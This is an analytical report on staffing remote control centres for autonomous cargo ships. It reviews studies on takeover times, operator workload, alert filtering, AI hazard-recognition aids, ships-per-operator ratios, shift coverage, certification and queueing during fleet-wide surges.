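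The clearest lesson is to alert the watchstander earlier, since everyone took over in time when they had 60 seconds. A minute may still be much too short for a cargo ship, which covers about 370 metres in that time at 12 knots and may need longer to stop. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels that suggest takeover times above 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. To give earlier warnings, the software must predict further ahead, so it will raise more alarms about encounters that would have resolved themselves.

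### More ships and more strain

For *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (2023), Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues ran two simulator exercises, with gamers as novices and navigators as experts. Participants found supervising three ships more demanding than supervising one. An experiment at the Dutch research institute MARIN extended the comparison to six ships.

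Display design also affected how well the navigators understood the situation, and some designs were particularly hard for novices. A supervision ratio that is manageable with one set of displays can therefore be excessive with another. Two of the four authors worked for Kongsberg, which develops remote-operation displays, but the finding that more ships mean more work is unlikely to help the company sell them.

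In *EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations*, Kari, Gausdal and Steinert looked for signs of strain in brain activity. Three men who worked in the maritime industry wore caps with 32 electrodes while reading quietly and during two simulated watches of 10 to 15 minutes. The easy watch had three ships in daylight and a calm sea, with at least five other vessels nearby. The hard watch had five ships at night in strong wind, with at least fifteen other vessels, radio calls and two risks of an accident.

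All three men reported a higher workload on the hard watch. In their questionnaire answers, stress from the number of ships (p = 0.02) and the weather (p = 0.008) rose significantly, but stress from radio calls and the risk of an accident did not. Their faster brain rhythms (beta and gamma) rose with the number of ships and worse weather. The link was moderate or strong at some electrodes in two of the men, but weak in the third.

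These results are too unreliable to guide the size of a watch. The two watches differed in every condition, so the recordings cannot separate the effect of two extra ships from that of darkness and wind. The 42,000 brain samples came from only three people, none of them an experienced remote operator. Two printed p-values, 0.15 for workload and 0.94 for radio calls, do not match the test statistics beside them, which give about 0.015 and 0.094. The corrected values support the paper's conclusions. An overall workload score of 18.5 is harder to explain, because the paper describes a rating scale of 1 to 7, and a weighted average of those ratings cannot exceed 7.

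The method may eventually be useful because it can show a peak in workload during a watch that a questionnaire would average out. For now, a centre would learn more from counting how often its watchstanders respond late.

### How long experienced masters need

Wróbel and colleagues studied the question by looking at conventional ships. From the master's point of view, a ship under a junior officer is somewhat like an autonomous one. It sails without the master's help until somebody calls the master, who then has to find out what is wrong and take charge. In their 2025 survey, 47 master mariners answered an online questionnaire about such calls.

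The masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. The longest answers were 10 and 30 minutes. More experienced masters did not report shorter times (correlation −0.007).

The masters recalled needing an average of 3.2 minutes to respond to their most recent emergency call, with 10.3 minutes available. For their most stressful call, they recalled needing 3.1 minutes, with 8.1 available. They seem to have responded at about the same speed whatever the urgency, presumably because they could not judge it until they arrived. The average margin of five minutes in the stressful cases is comfortable, but the margin in some cases may be much smaller. If a master needs ten minutes to take control, a ship doing 12 knots will travel two nautical miles in that time.

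These times include the walk to the bridge, which a watchstander already at a desk does not have to make. But the master can look out of a window on arrival, has only one ship to think about, and has an officer who can explain the problem. Of 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the officer's handover as effective and one rated it ineffective. For the bridge's alarms and messages, 18 rated them effective and 11 ineffective. An uncrewed ship has no officer aboard to hand over, so the watchstander has to start with the alarms and messages.

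The survey relies on the memories of a small group of volunteers and includes no measured takeovers. Still, it suggests that taking over a large ship with an unfamiliar problem would probably take minutes rather than seconds. The five minutes assumed for the backup centre seem reasonable for a ship in trouble, and perhaps too cautious for one sailing normally.

The masters did not mention fire when they listed the usual reasons for a call, but several named it when the researchers asked for the most stressful one. A supplier who designs alerts from a list of frequent problems could leave out some of the worst.

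### Quieter screens and fewer alerts

The SEAMLESS displays are meant to reduce the load of monitoring by showing only critical information until a ship has difficulty. They could also help the watchstander find the right ship faster. In the NTNU experiment, participants with three ferries had to switch the main view between them and work out which one needed help first. A display that enlarges the ship in trouble would show them where to look.

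It does not show them how the trouble began. Operators who tried an interface built by Christensen and colleagues wanted to see when the software had first and last detected a hazard. They also wanted the interface to mark the hazard in the camera picture, so that they did not have to check a separate map, and to show at all times who was in control. These requests come from only five sessions, but they are easy to meet. A replay of the last two minutes would also be simple to add.

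Sparse screens can leave the watchstander with even less to attend to in quiet hours. Cheng and colleagues, drawing partly on research into automated cars, suggest giving operators suitable activities to keep them attentive. For a centre, the best activity is probably a scheduled check of each ship, with a short note on its traffic and faults, because it also gives the watchstander some knowledge of the ship before a takeover.

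Alert filtering suppresses messages that software classifies as unimportant. Suppose each of the eighteen ships sends two alerts an hour, and one alert in 100 requires a takeover. Suppose the filter blocks 90% of the unimportant alerts and, by mistake, 2% of the important ones.

| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts at each desk | One every 5 minutes | One every 46 minutes |
| Share of displayed alerts that call for a takeover | 1% | 9% |
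| Important alerts that nobody sees | None | One every 6 days across the fleet |

The filter makes each alert much more believable, and people respond better to alarms they believe. But even a filter that passes 98% of important alerts blocks one from reaching the centre nearly every week. A safer design ranks doubtful alerts lower instead of deleting them, and never filters certain types, such as fire or a lost rudder. The filter also leaves about 45 minutes between alerts, so staying vigilant becomes a problem again.

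### Explanations of what the ship intends

A watchstander may see that a ship has altered course but not know why. The display could show the reason, such as "Giving way to the ferry on the right; back on route in four minutes," and the watchstander could check it against the picture. If there is no ferry on the right, the software has probably misread its sensors, and the watchstander learns this before the ship gets into difficulty.

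Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of such transparency and related subjects and found that unsafe human actions cluster around handovers and emergencies. They recommend displays that show collision risk on the chart and the rule behind each manoeuvre. They also propose estimating the watchstander's condition in real time and adjusting the amount of explanation to match, so that an overloaded person sees less text.

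An adaptive display is a sensible idea, but it adds another program that can make mistakes. If it wrongly classifies a watchstander as overloaded, it may hide the sentence they need. Until trials show that adapting the display helps, a fixed format seems preferable, with one short line on the ship's intention and the details a click away. Operators in Christensen and colleagues' study also preferred short phrases to dense text under time pressure.

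### Models that recognise hazards

Conventional navigation software calculates distances and courses. It may treat a diver's flag as another small object to pass, without recognising that there are people under the water. Vision-language models, which are AI models that can interpret pictures and describe them in words, might recognise what the flag means.

Christensen and colleagues tested a range of language models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person overboard, a fire and a warning sign. Some of the fires and signs were added with AI image editing. Another language model compared each answer with a human-written description and scored it from 0 to 1 for recognising the hazard, explaining its importance and suggesting a sensible response. The best model scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds. A faster one scored 0.83 in less than six seconds, which makes it much more useful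 during a takeover.

The misses were concentrated where a watchstander would most want help. Of the answers about diver's flags, 64% fell in the worst quarter of all answers, compared with 30% of those about people overboard and 1% of those about fires. A watchstander is likely to notice a burning boat without help but could easily miss a head in the water on a screen shared by six ships.

Choosing a manoeuvre was harder than describing the scene. The system drew possible paths on the picture, and the model chose one of them or told the vessel to hold position. In 68% of the scenes, the best model chose an option that most human raters found acceptable. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45%, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%. The uncertainty ranges for these three figures overlap because there were so few scenes. In simulations of the ten fire scenes,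 the chosen path took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute, but in the worst case the vessel ended almost a metre closer.

The researchers also tried the whole sequence on a real vessel five times. It worked, although a person raised each alert by hand and the model took about 30 seconds to respond. The trial showed that the parts work together, but not whether the system can notice an unusual situation by itself. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may respond faster and spot small objects better.

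Such a model seems most useful as a second lookout that can flag hazards but is never used to confirm that the water is clear. The watchstander then benefits when it detects a hazard, and its misses do less harm.

### When the aid misleads or fails

One objection to all these aids is that people stop checking what a reliable aid checks for them. After a year of correct warnings, a watchstander may take the absence of a warning as proof of safety. The NTNU experiment could not test this because each participant had only one session. It did find that without a warning, when 20 seconds were available, the share of timely takeovers fell from 100% to 75% with one ferry and from 75% to zero with three. A watchstander who had come to rely on the warning might do even worse.

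Christensen and colleagues found that models sometimes recommended a plausible action, such as slowing down or keeping clear, without recognising the hazard. A busy watchstander who reads fluent advice such as "proceed slowly, keep a good lookout" may wrongly assume that the model has understood the scene. The display should therefore require the model to name the object and mark it in the picture, so that the watchstander can check it at a glance.

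An aid used on eighteen ships is also a shared component, so it can cause common-cause failures just as the navigation program can. A model that mistakes a diver's flag for a buoy will tend to do so on every ship. Christensen and colleagues ran the model three times on each scene in their manoeuvre tests and took the majority choice. This removes some random errors, but the three runs share the model's systematic errors, much like programs written by one AI model. The models also ran on their providers' servers, so a similar aid would stop working across the whole fleet if the ships lost their internet link. The researchers suggest testing smaller models that can run on board or in the centre.

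The centre can detect that an aid has crashed if the program sends a regular signal while it is running. An aid that keeps running but misses hazards is harder to detect. The centre could test for this every day by feeding the aid recorded scenes with known hazards, away from the live controls, and alerting the watch if it misses one. Watchstanders can practise for these failures in simulator sessions where the aid is silent or wrong without warning.

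The risk of overreliance is a reason to separate the warning from the navigation program, using different software and preferably different sensors, but not to leave out a warning that helped as much as the one at NTNU. If the same perception model both steers the ship and raises the alarm, then when it fails to detect a barge, the ship will take a dangerous course and no alarm will sound.

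## How many ships per watchstander and how many people per centre

The illustrative fleet has six ships per watchstander, which matches the estimate for the open ocean from MUNIN, a project that ran from 2012 to 2015. Six is probably too high near a coast or a port. The ratio also covers only part of the staff, because a centre needs engineers and other specialists, and enough people to fill every desk at night, at weekends and during holidays.

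### Where the figure of six came from

MUNIN chose a dry bulk carrier on a deep-sea voyage as its example, partly because the cargo was low-risk and the ship could sail slowly. NTNU's *Human factors in unmanned navigation* adds that the ship would sail uncrewed only on the ocean passage and would have a crew aboard whenever it entered or left port. The watchstander would therefore never have to berth it.

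*Remote Operation Centres for Autonomous Ships*, an unsigned summary, describes the intended routine. It draws on later papers by Thomas Porathe, whose group at Chalmers University in Sweden was responsible for MUNIN's shore centre. A watchstander would spend about ten minutes "virtually onboard" one ship, checking its progress, systems, traffic and weather, then move to the next. A watchstander with six ships would visit each one once an hour. The planners wanted a centre for about 100 ships, with three control rooms, each with six operators and a supervisor. Operators would monitor fewer ships in heavier traffic.

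MUNIN's main hypothesis, according to its *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (2015), was that an operator could "monitor and control 6 unmanned vessels at the same time". Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, objects that MUNIN did not explain how it chose six or how it tested the number, and that it marked its own results as inconclusive. Six therefore seems to have been a reasonable guess that the project never confirmed.

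Arholm describes another routine, in which the watchstander inspects each ship for five minutes and then watches all six together for half an hour. This lets the watchstander spend up to half an hour on a takeover and still inspect every ship within the hour. If each inspection takes ten minutes, the six inspections fill the hour, so a ten-minute takeover makes the watchstander miss a ship.

### The fan-out formula

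Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the "fan-out". They estimate it from two times. The interaction time, IT, is how long a machine needs the person's attention. The neglect time, NT, is how long it can then work acceptably without any. While one ship sails unattended, the watchstander can visit NT / IT others, so the total is

N = NT / IT + 1.

A ten-minute visit and 50 minutes of neglect give 50 / 10 + 1 = 6 ships, which is MUNIN's number. Planning to visit each ship for ten minutes in every hour already sets the neglect time at 50 minutes, so the match does not support the estimate. The formula cannot show whether a ship is safe for that long. For MUNIN's other routine, with five-minute visits, it gives 55 / 5 + 1 = 12 ships, because it also fills the half hour that the planners had kept free.

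A later version adds waiting time, WT. This is the time during which a ship needs help but gets none, perhaps because the watchstander has not noticed or is still working out what is happening:

N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

The German shipping magazine HANSA (2021) describes a disagreement about how long this should take. Engineers want an operator to take over within seconds, so that a person can solve problems the software cannot, while human-factors specialists stress the time needed to get back into the situation. The magazine puts the choice as six seconds or six minutes. With six seconds of waiting, the formula still gives almost six ships. Longer waits reduce the number quickly:

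| Waiting time per visit | Result of the formula | Whole ships |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6 |
| 2 minutes | 5.2 | 5 |
| 6 minutes | 4.1 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 3.5 | 3 |

The formula counts all waiting as time the watchstander is busy. That is right for the minutes spent understanding a situation, but counting the minutes a ship queues while the watchstander helps another makes the estimate of how many ships one person can handle too low. Using averages and assuming that ships need attention in an orderly sequence pushes the estimate too high. The formula is more useful for seeing which factors change the number of ships per watchstander than for setting that number.

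### One, three or six ships at MARIN

Arholm tested the effect of the number of ships directly in a master's thesis at MARIN. He recruited 13 men aged 21 to 72 who were maritime students, current or former mariners, or vessel traffic services workers. Each supervised one, three or six simulated cargo ships off the Dutch coast and Barcelona during four half-hour sessions. The first session had no planned problems. The other three, in random order, included another ship that broke the collision rules, a vessel that suddenly appeared on the chart, and a rudder failure.

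After each session, the men rated their workload and how well they had understood the situation. The simulator recorded how close their ships came to the vessels in the incidents, and eye-tracking showed how quickly the men reacted.

| | One ship | Three ships | Six ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Awareness of the situation (lower is better) | 1.82 | 2.55 | 2.61 |
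| Average reaction time | 37 seconds | 25 seconds | 52 seconds |

Ratings of workload and awareness differed significantly only between one ship and six (p = 0.038 and 0.048, respectively). The thesis concludes that the system failed to support awareness of more than one ship, but the difference between one ship and three was not significant. That may well be because the groups were small, since the average ratings for three ships were close to those for six. Neither reaction times nor passing distances differed significantly, and the men with three ships reacted fastest on average, probably by chance.

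Arholm lost one eye-tracking recording from the six-ship group, so the reaction times come from only four people in each group. Given how widely the times varied, an experiment would need nearly 60 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 15-second gap between one ship and six. The failure to detect a difference therefore means very little, and an owner cannot use it to argue that six ships are as safe as one.

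The participants' errors are more informative than the averages. Twice, a participant with six ships took manual control of one to slow it down, turned to the others, and returned to find it aground. Both accidents happened in the session without a planned incident. Others took control of the wrong ship, and at least one ship grounded as a result. Everyone with more than one ship focused on a single ship for too long at some point. When the vessel suddenly appeared on the chart, most participants had a collision or grounding.

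Some of this was due to the screens. Checking how close another vessel would pass took eight clicks, and selecting a ship on one display did not select it on all the others. Arholm had left out audible alarms so that people would not rely on them. A better control station might make three or even six ships manageable. But most participants thought the simulated traffic was too light, so a real coastal watch could be harder.

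Supervising only one ship was not ideal either, as the men who did so tapped their fingers, whistled and took phone calls. When Arholm asked how many ships one person could supervise safely, the answers ranged from two to more than ten. The most common answer was four, but only three people gave it.

### Why the ratio changes during a voyage

The available numbers for real and planned centres are hard to compare because they describe different jobs. Massterly's shore engineer looks after three ships, but crews aboard still navigate them. The closest example to full remote navigation in *Next Generation Maritime Workforce Planning* (Rizvanolli and John, 2025) is a German canal trial by HGK Shipping, in which an operator in Duisburg steers one cargo ship by joystick from 400 kilometres away. The paper also reports that the classification society DNV has approved Ocean Infinity's remote operations.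 The published staffing figure for that company's 78-metre ships is a crew of 16 instead of 50, which doesn't show how many ships each person on shore supervises.

The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned CMOROC, a study of planned centres. Its report, *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), gives an example with four ferries on a short route. Two people each monitor two ferries during the crossing, but each ferry needs its own navigator when it berths.

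| Case | Ships per person | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUNIN's bulk carriers | 6 | Monitoring on the open ocean | Research estimate |
| Massterly's cargo ships | 3 | Machinery only, with crews aboard | In service |
| CMOROC's ferries, crossing | 2 | Monitoring | Planning example |
| CMOROC's ferries, berthing | 1 | Direct control | Planning example |
| HGK Shipping's cargo ship | 1 | Steering on a canal | Trial |

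The fan-out formula explains much of this spread. Each ship takes up a share of its watchstander's time equal to IT / (IT + NT), and the watchstander is fully occupied when the shares add up to one. If a ship in open sea needs ten minutes of attention followed by 50 without, its share is one sixth. If a ship in coastal traffic needs ten minutes followed by 20 without, its share is one third. A ship entering port has a share of one if it needs attention all the time.

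If all eighteen ships in the illustrative fleet are in open sea, they fill exactly three desks. If instead twelve are in open sea, four are in coastal traffic and two are entering port, they need 2 + 1.3 + 2 = 5.3 watchstanders. The centre then needs six people on watch but has three, even though operations are normal and nothing has failed.

Bad weather also shortens the neglect time. A gale can shorten it for every ship in a sea area at once, so an owner should check both the forecast and the timetable before setting the size of a watch. Jung and colleagues give three main factors: the timing of demanding manoeuvres, the local conditions and the level of safety required. They reject any "one-size-fits-all solution". A passenger ferry, for example, needs faster help in an emergency than a cargo ship with nobody aboard.

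The owner can change some of these conditions. Rizvanolli and John note that the workload rises substantially if two ships reach port at the same time, so delaying one of them by half an hour can mean the centre needs one fewer desk. In the ferry example, the centre needs four navigators for berthing because the timetable has all four ferries berthing at the same time.

Jung and colleagues recommend assigning sister ships to the same person, because switching between differently equipped ships can lead to mistakes. In a fleet with several navigation programs, this conflicts with spreading the ships that run each program across desks so that a fault in one program does not send all the resulting calls to the same person. A centre could reduce the conflict by using the same screens and alarms for every program, although the ships would still behave differently.

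### How many people make up a watch

CMOROC divides the work of a centre into six roles. A fleet supervisor keeps an overview of ships and staff and makes decisions in critical situations. Navigators monitor ships, and senior navigators take direct control, for example to berth a ship. Senior engineers analyse faults and plan maintenance, and engineers do routine technical tasks. A system administrator looks after the computers and communications.

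For ships with no crew aboard, Jung and colleagues set a minimum of four people per shift:

- a senior navigator as fleet supervisor
- another senior navigator
- a senior engineer
- a system administrator

That makes four people but only three qualifications, since the supervisor is also a senior navigator. The centre starts with no lower-level navigators or engineers because the senior ones can do their work. It adds them as the workload grows, and adds more senior navigators if several ships need direct control at the same time.

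Supervising should be a separate job from ordinary watchstanding. Jung and colleagues argue that nobody can berth one ship and monitor others at the same time, so somebody has to keep an overview while a colleague steers. The minimum watch has two navigators, so two simultaneous berthings leave nobody free to supervise.

In the ferry example, the centre has eleven people for four ships: four senior navigators for the berths and one in reserve, two navigators to monitor, a supervisor, two senior engineers and a system administrator. Owners have a smaller crew in mind. The example for six feeders, small container ships on short sea routes, has more people monitoring and fewer in direct control. Two ships can berth at once, but only one person is assigned to direct control, with no explanation of who would handle the other ship.

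These numbers come from an analysis of tasks, supported by interviews, workshops and observations on ships. Nobody has tested whether four people can run a centre. The model is useful because it shows which jobs a simple supervision ratio leaves out. For the illustrative fleet, it would add a supervisor, a senior engineer and a system administrator to the three watchstanders, and at least one of the watchstanders should be a senior navigator. That would put six people on duty for eighteen ships, or three ships per person.

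Rizvanolli and John calculated how moving navigation ashore would change the staffing of a 100-metre container ship with a crew of eleven. After all the navigational watches moved to a centre, the ship still needed nine people aboard, including the master and the second officer, who supervised manoeuvres and pilot boarding. Three more officers worked on shore, so the total rose to twelve.

If those three officers could serve several identical ships, the number of people per ship would be 9 + 3 / N:

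| Ships sharing the three shore officers | People per ship |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 9.5 |

Going from one ship per watchstander to two saves one and a half people per ship, while going from three to six saves only half a person. The extra saving from a high ratio is small compared with the attention each ship loses. Going from one ship to two also saves the most on uncrewed ships, although total staffing can fall much further there because nobody remains aboard.

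### Filling one desk around the clock

Keeping one person on watch at all times takes 8,760 hours of work a year. Suppose a watchstander works eight-hour shifts five days a week, or 260 days a year, and misses 25 days for leave, ten for public holidays, eight for sickness and seven for training. That leaves 210 shifts, or 1,680 hours, so covering the watch takes 5.2 employees.

This leaves no time for a handover or a break. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703* (2024), its guidance on remote operators of uncrewed workboats, calls for watches that overlap long enough for a full handover and breaks that include fresh air and natural light. If the incoming watchstander needs five minutes to understand each of six ships, as in the earlier example of a backup centre, the overlap is half an hour.

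| What the schedule covers | Hours of work a day | Employees per desk | Employees for three desks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at the desk | 24 | 5.2 | 16 |
| Plus a 30-minute overlap at each of three changes of watch | 25.5 | 5.5 | 17 |
| Plus cover for a one-hour break in each watch | 28.5 | 6.2 | 19 |

A centre with three desks therefore needs to employ about 19 watchstanders. If it also keeps a supervisor, a senior engineer and a system administrator on duty at all times, it needs about 37 employees. Staff could probably do some of the engineering and computer work in office hours, with someone on call at night, but CMOROC's minimum applies to every shift.

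A ship's bridge needs a similar number of people. If three officers share the watches and each spends half the year on leave, the owner employs six per ship, or 108 for eighteen ships. With three ships per watchstander instead of six, the centre would need six watchstander desks and about 56 employees in total, roughly half the number of bridge officers. An owner who expects to save money only at six ships per person has probably overlooked some other cost, or is trying to save more than is safe for the fleet.

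Rizvanolli and John point out that seafarers are always on the ship and can help at short notice, while shore staff work to a schedule. An off-duty watchstander may be at home, a drive away from the centre, with no obligation to answer the phone unless the owner pays for it. How many people a centre should keep in reserve depends on how often its ships need help at the same time.

### Watches at night

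Ships sail at night, so some watchstanders have to work when they would normally sleep. *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2023) compared day and evening watches in a simulator. Six male postgraduate students of navigation each controlled one container ship near the Chinese port of Yantian, once from 08:00 to 12:00 and once from 19:00 to 23:00. After every 25 minutes, they stopped for tests of sleepiness, workload and reaction time.

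| Measure | Day | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 to 9 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Workload score | 36 | 44 |
| Reaction to a sound | 475 milliseconds | 536 milliseconds |
| Reaction that required a choice | 489 milliseconds | 533 milliseconds |

The four differences were statistically significant, but the difference in the simplest reaction test was not. Sleepiness rose for the first 1.5 to 2 hours and then levelled off. Workload did not change significantly during the watch, so a centre that measures only workload could miss the onset of fatigue.

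The slower reactions matter mainly as a sign of lower alertness, which could delay a person much longer when the task is to notice something unexpected on a screen. The extra 61 milliseconds have little direct effect, since a ship travelling at 12 knots moves less than half a metre in that time.

The evening session ended at 23:00, before the hours when people are normally sleepiest. The students also got regular breaks because they left the simulator every half hour for tests, and they had only one ship, which they controlled rather than monitored. A watch from midnight to 08:00, with six quiet ships and no interruptions, could be considerably worse. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the late hour from the effect of a long day beforehand, and six students are too few to set a maximum length for a watch. Li and colleagues suggest breaks and rotation between tasks, but tested neither.

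Arholm reports that MUNIN had a more ambitious solution, in which a chain of centres around the world would pass ships to one another so that everyone worked in daylight. Three centres with eight-hour days would need about the same number of watchstanders as one centre open 24 hours a day, because the total hours stay the same. But each of the eighteen ships would change centres three times a day, making 54 daily transfers of control, and each transfer could cause confusion about who is in charge. For a coastal fleet, shorter night watches with fewer ships per person seem more practical.

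### Training, certificates and time at sea

The UK has some of the most specific public guidance on who may take a remote watch. MGN 703 covers uncrewed vessels certified under the UK's Workboat Code and requires their operators to hold the same certificates as the crew of a comparable crewed vessel. Operators also need training in remote operations, emergency radio, cyber security, and the particular vessel and centre. The owner must provide enough people for normal work and emergencies, but MGN 703 does not limit how many vessels each operator may handle. If the centre falls below its minimum staffing, the vessel should enter a safe state until enough people are available.

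In June 2025 the MCA published a more detailed scheme, the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025). It is voluntary and leaves MGN 703 in force. The MCA's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) limits the pilot to operators of uncrewed vessels less than 24 metres long and below 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. Most cargo ships are well above those limits.

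The scheme has an operational level for watchkeepers and a management level for people who may serve as master. The MCA's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025) does not yet include engineers, although Massterly's shared supervision began with an engineer. Under the MCA's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025), candidates take these steps:

1. They complete a course of at least 40 hours and receive the operational certificate.
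2. They work in a centre for at least 120 hours over at least 15 days, and complete a record of set tasks.
3. They complete another course of at least 40 hours and receive the management certificate.

The whole path takes at least 200 hours, or five working weeks, on top of a maritime certificate. For operators of larger ships, CMOROC proposes 15 weeks of basic training, 15 weeks in service, 15 weeks of advanced training and then another eight weeks in service. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a small survey boat is easier to handle and does less damage than a cargo ship. But 120 hours of service is so short that an operator could finish the UK path without ever seeing a real emergency, so the quality of the simulator exercises matters a great deal.

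By August 2026, the MCA's list of approved course providers, *Generic MASS Remote Operator Training Course* (2026), included a Royal Navy squadron and Fugro's training centre in Plymouth. The Navy's course was not open to the public.

Both the UK pilot and CMOROC require a maritime certificate before someone can train as a remote navigator. Jung and colleagues consulted experts, who agreed that the skills needed to manage a ship at sea are also needed on shore. A navigator has to judge whether a fishing boat will turn, understand a hurried radio call, and know how a loaded ship behaves in a following sea. Software may do these things most of the time, but the watchstander has to handle the cases it can't.

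The argument against a strict requirement for sea experience is that it does not teach people to supervise software. In the NTNU experiment, neither navigators nor gamers were clearly better at taking over a small ferry. Arholm cites a 1994 study in which airline pilots relied too heavily on automation more often than students did, on a task unrelated to flying. He also describes a small maritime study in which all but one of the people without special training missed a failure that raised no alarm. Experience may help watchstanders choose the right manoeuvre, but they still need practice in recognising when the software is wrong.

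A sea-certificate requirement reserves the new shore jobs for people who are already seafarers, which gives seafarers' unions a reason to support it. Owners have mixed interests. They want experienced people whom regulators and customers will trust, and OMS Group advertises its use of certified master mariners. But the requirement also makes them recruit from the limited supply of officers that remote operation is supposed to stretch. MarineLink describes a SeaBot Maritime course designed to build on existing maritime experience, so at least one training company also assumes that its students have been to sea.

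The supply of experienced people may shrink if remote operation succeeds, because ships without crews offer no junior posts where future watchstanders can learn. Under the UK pilot, remote watchkeeping also counts towards renewing a sea certificate, so someone could keep the certificate valid for many years without going to sea again. This is convenient for staff, but it means a current certificate does not prove recent experience aboard.

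CMOROC separates monitoring from direct control, so a centre could use it to test a less strict rule. The centre could train people without sea experience to monitor ships, while a senior navigator with a sea certificate stays on watch and handles every takeover. If these trainees spotted problems in simulator tests as reliably as former officers, the owner could recruit more widely for monitoring. That result would not justify giving each senior navigator more ships, because the number of people able to take control would be the same.

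## When many ships need help at the same moment

A watch that copes easily with an average day can be far too small for a surge, a burst of requests for help from several ships at once. In the illustrative fleet, the three watchstanders can take more than 99.9% of ordinary calls immediately. But if a shared fault makes all eighteen ships call together, the last three wait two and a half hours.

### Eighteen unrelated callers

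Assume that each ship calls for help once every 50 hours on average, as in the earlier example of alert filtering, and that each call occupies one watchstander for 30 minutes. The 18 ships then make 18 / 50 = 0.36 calls an hour, or about nine a day. The average number of calls in progress is a = 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, so the three watchstanders spend 6% of their time on calls.

Engineers use the Erlang C formula to decide how many operators a telephone exchange needs. It gives the chance that a caller finds everyone busy. For three watchstanders,

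P = b / (1 + a + a²/2 + b), where b = (a³/6) × 3 / (3 − a).

The terms 1, a and a²/2 are the relative chances of no call, one call and two calls in progress. The term b covers three or more, when a new caller has to wait. With a = 0.18, b is 0.00103 and the four terms add up to 1.1972, so the chance of waiting is 0.00103 / 1.1972, or 0.09%.

The fleet makes about 3,150 calls a year. With three watchstanders on duty, fewer than three of those calls have to wait, for about 11 minutes on average. Two watchstanders would answer 98.5% of calls immediately, so an owner who looked only at these figures might decide that the third is unnecessary.

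### All eighteen at once

Now suppose a shared fault makes every ship need help at the same moment. The watchstanders start on three ships, move on to the next three after 30 minutes, and work through the fleet in six groups. The groups wait 0, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 minutes, an average of 75. They finish with the last group after three hours.

To start on every ship within 30 minutes, the watch has to get through the fleet in two groups, which takes nine people.

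| Watchstanders | Chance that an ordinary caller waits | Average wait if all 18 call | Wait for the last ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 120 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 3 | 0.09% | 75 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 6 | Almost none | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 9 | Almost none | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 18 | Almost none | None | None |

Staffing nine desks under the shift pattern assumed earlier means employing about 56 watchstanders instead of 19. Few owners will pay for that many when those on duty would spend 2% of their time on calls on an ordinary day.

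Average demand barely reflects the problem. One surge a year adds 18 calls to about 3,150, an increase of less than 0.6%, but it makes 15 ships wait a total of 22.5 hours. All the year's unrelated calls together cause about half an hour of waiting.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied how to staff a remote support centre for driverless cars when requests arrive in batches. They distinguish between the chance that everyone is already busy when a batch arrives and the chance that the batch needs more people than are free. The two are the same when calls arrive singly, but when eighteen calls reach three watchstanders at once, the chance that all three are already busy is still 0.09%, while the chance that too few are free is 100%. Erlang C measures only the chance that everyone is already busy. Daw and colleagues conclude that a centre still needs far fewer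 people than putting a safety driver in every car would. However, their batches come mainly from a system that deliberately splits one car's question among many helpers, so this conclusion may not apply to a fault that stops a whole fleet.

### Testing the assumptions

The 75-minute figure assumes that every call takes exactly half an hour and that all the ships call at the same moment. Different assumptions would change the figure a good deal, though not always for the worse.

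| Assumption about the surge | Average wait | Wait for the last ship |
|---|---|---|
| 18 calls at once, 30 minutes each | 75 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Call lengths vary randomly, averaging 30 minutes | 67 minutes | 150 minutes on average |
| Calls take 45 minutes each | 113 minutes | 225 minutes |
| Calls take 10 minutes each after the first three | 42 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Calls arrive evenly over one hour | 50 minutes | 100 minutes |
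| Calls arrive evenly over three hours | None | None |

Calls could plausibly be shorter if all the ships have the same fault, because a watchstander who has solved it once knows what to do next time. But they could just as plausibly be longer if the fault is new and the engineer who could explain it has to ask about eighteen ships.

The last row shows why a repeated failure is usually less of a staffing problem than a simultaneous one. Three people can handle six half-hour calls an hour, so eighteen calls spread over an afternoon cause no queue.

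Calls can also cause further calls. Daw and colleagues mention queueing models in which each arrival makes another more likely soon afterwards. This could happen in a narrow channel if one ship stops and the next cannot pass it within its approved limits, so both call for help. Erlang C treats the two calls as independent.

### One takeover leaves seventeen ships to two people

Even a single takeover strains the centre, because it leaves the other two watchstanders with eight and nine ships. At ten minutes per visit, a round of nine ships takes 90 minutes instead of 60. To finish within the hour, the watchstander has to cut each visit to less than seven minutes.

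| Calls in progress | Share of the time | Ships left to watch | Time for one full round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 18 among three people | 60 minutes |
| One | 15%, or 3.6 hours a day | 17 between two people | 80 or 90 minutes |
| Two | 1.4%, or 20 minutes a day | 16 for one person | 160 minutes |
| Three or more | 0.09%, or 8 hours a year | 15 or fewer, with nobody free | No rounds |

Erlang C treats a watchstander as free whenever no ship is calling, and it records a wait only when a ship calls for help, which a ship whose software has missed a barge does not do. When one person is watching sixteen ships, such a failure could easily go unnoticed for two hours, and the centre's statistics would still show an immediate answer to every call.

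### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

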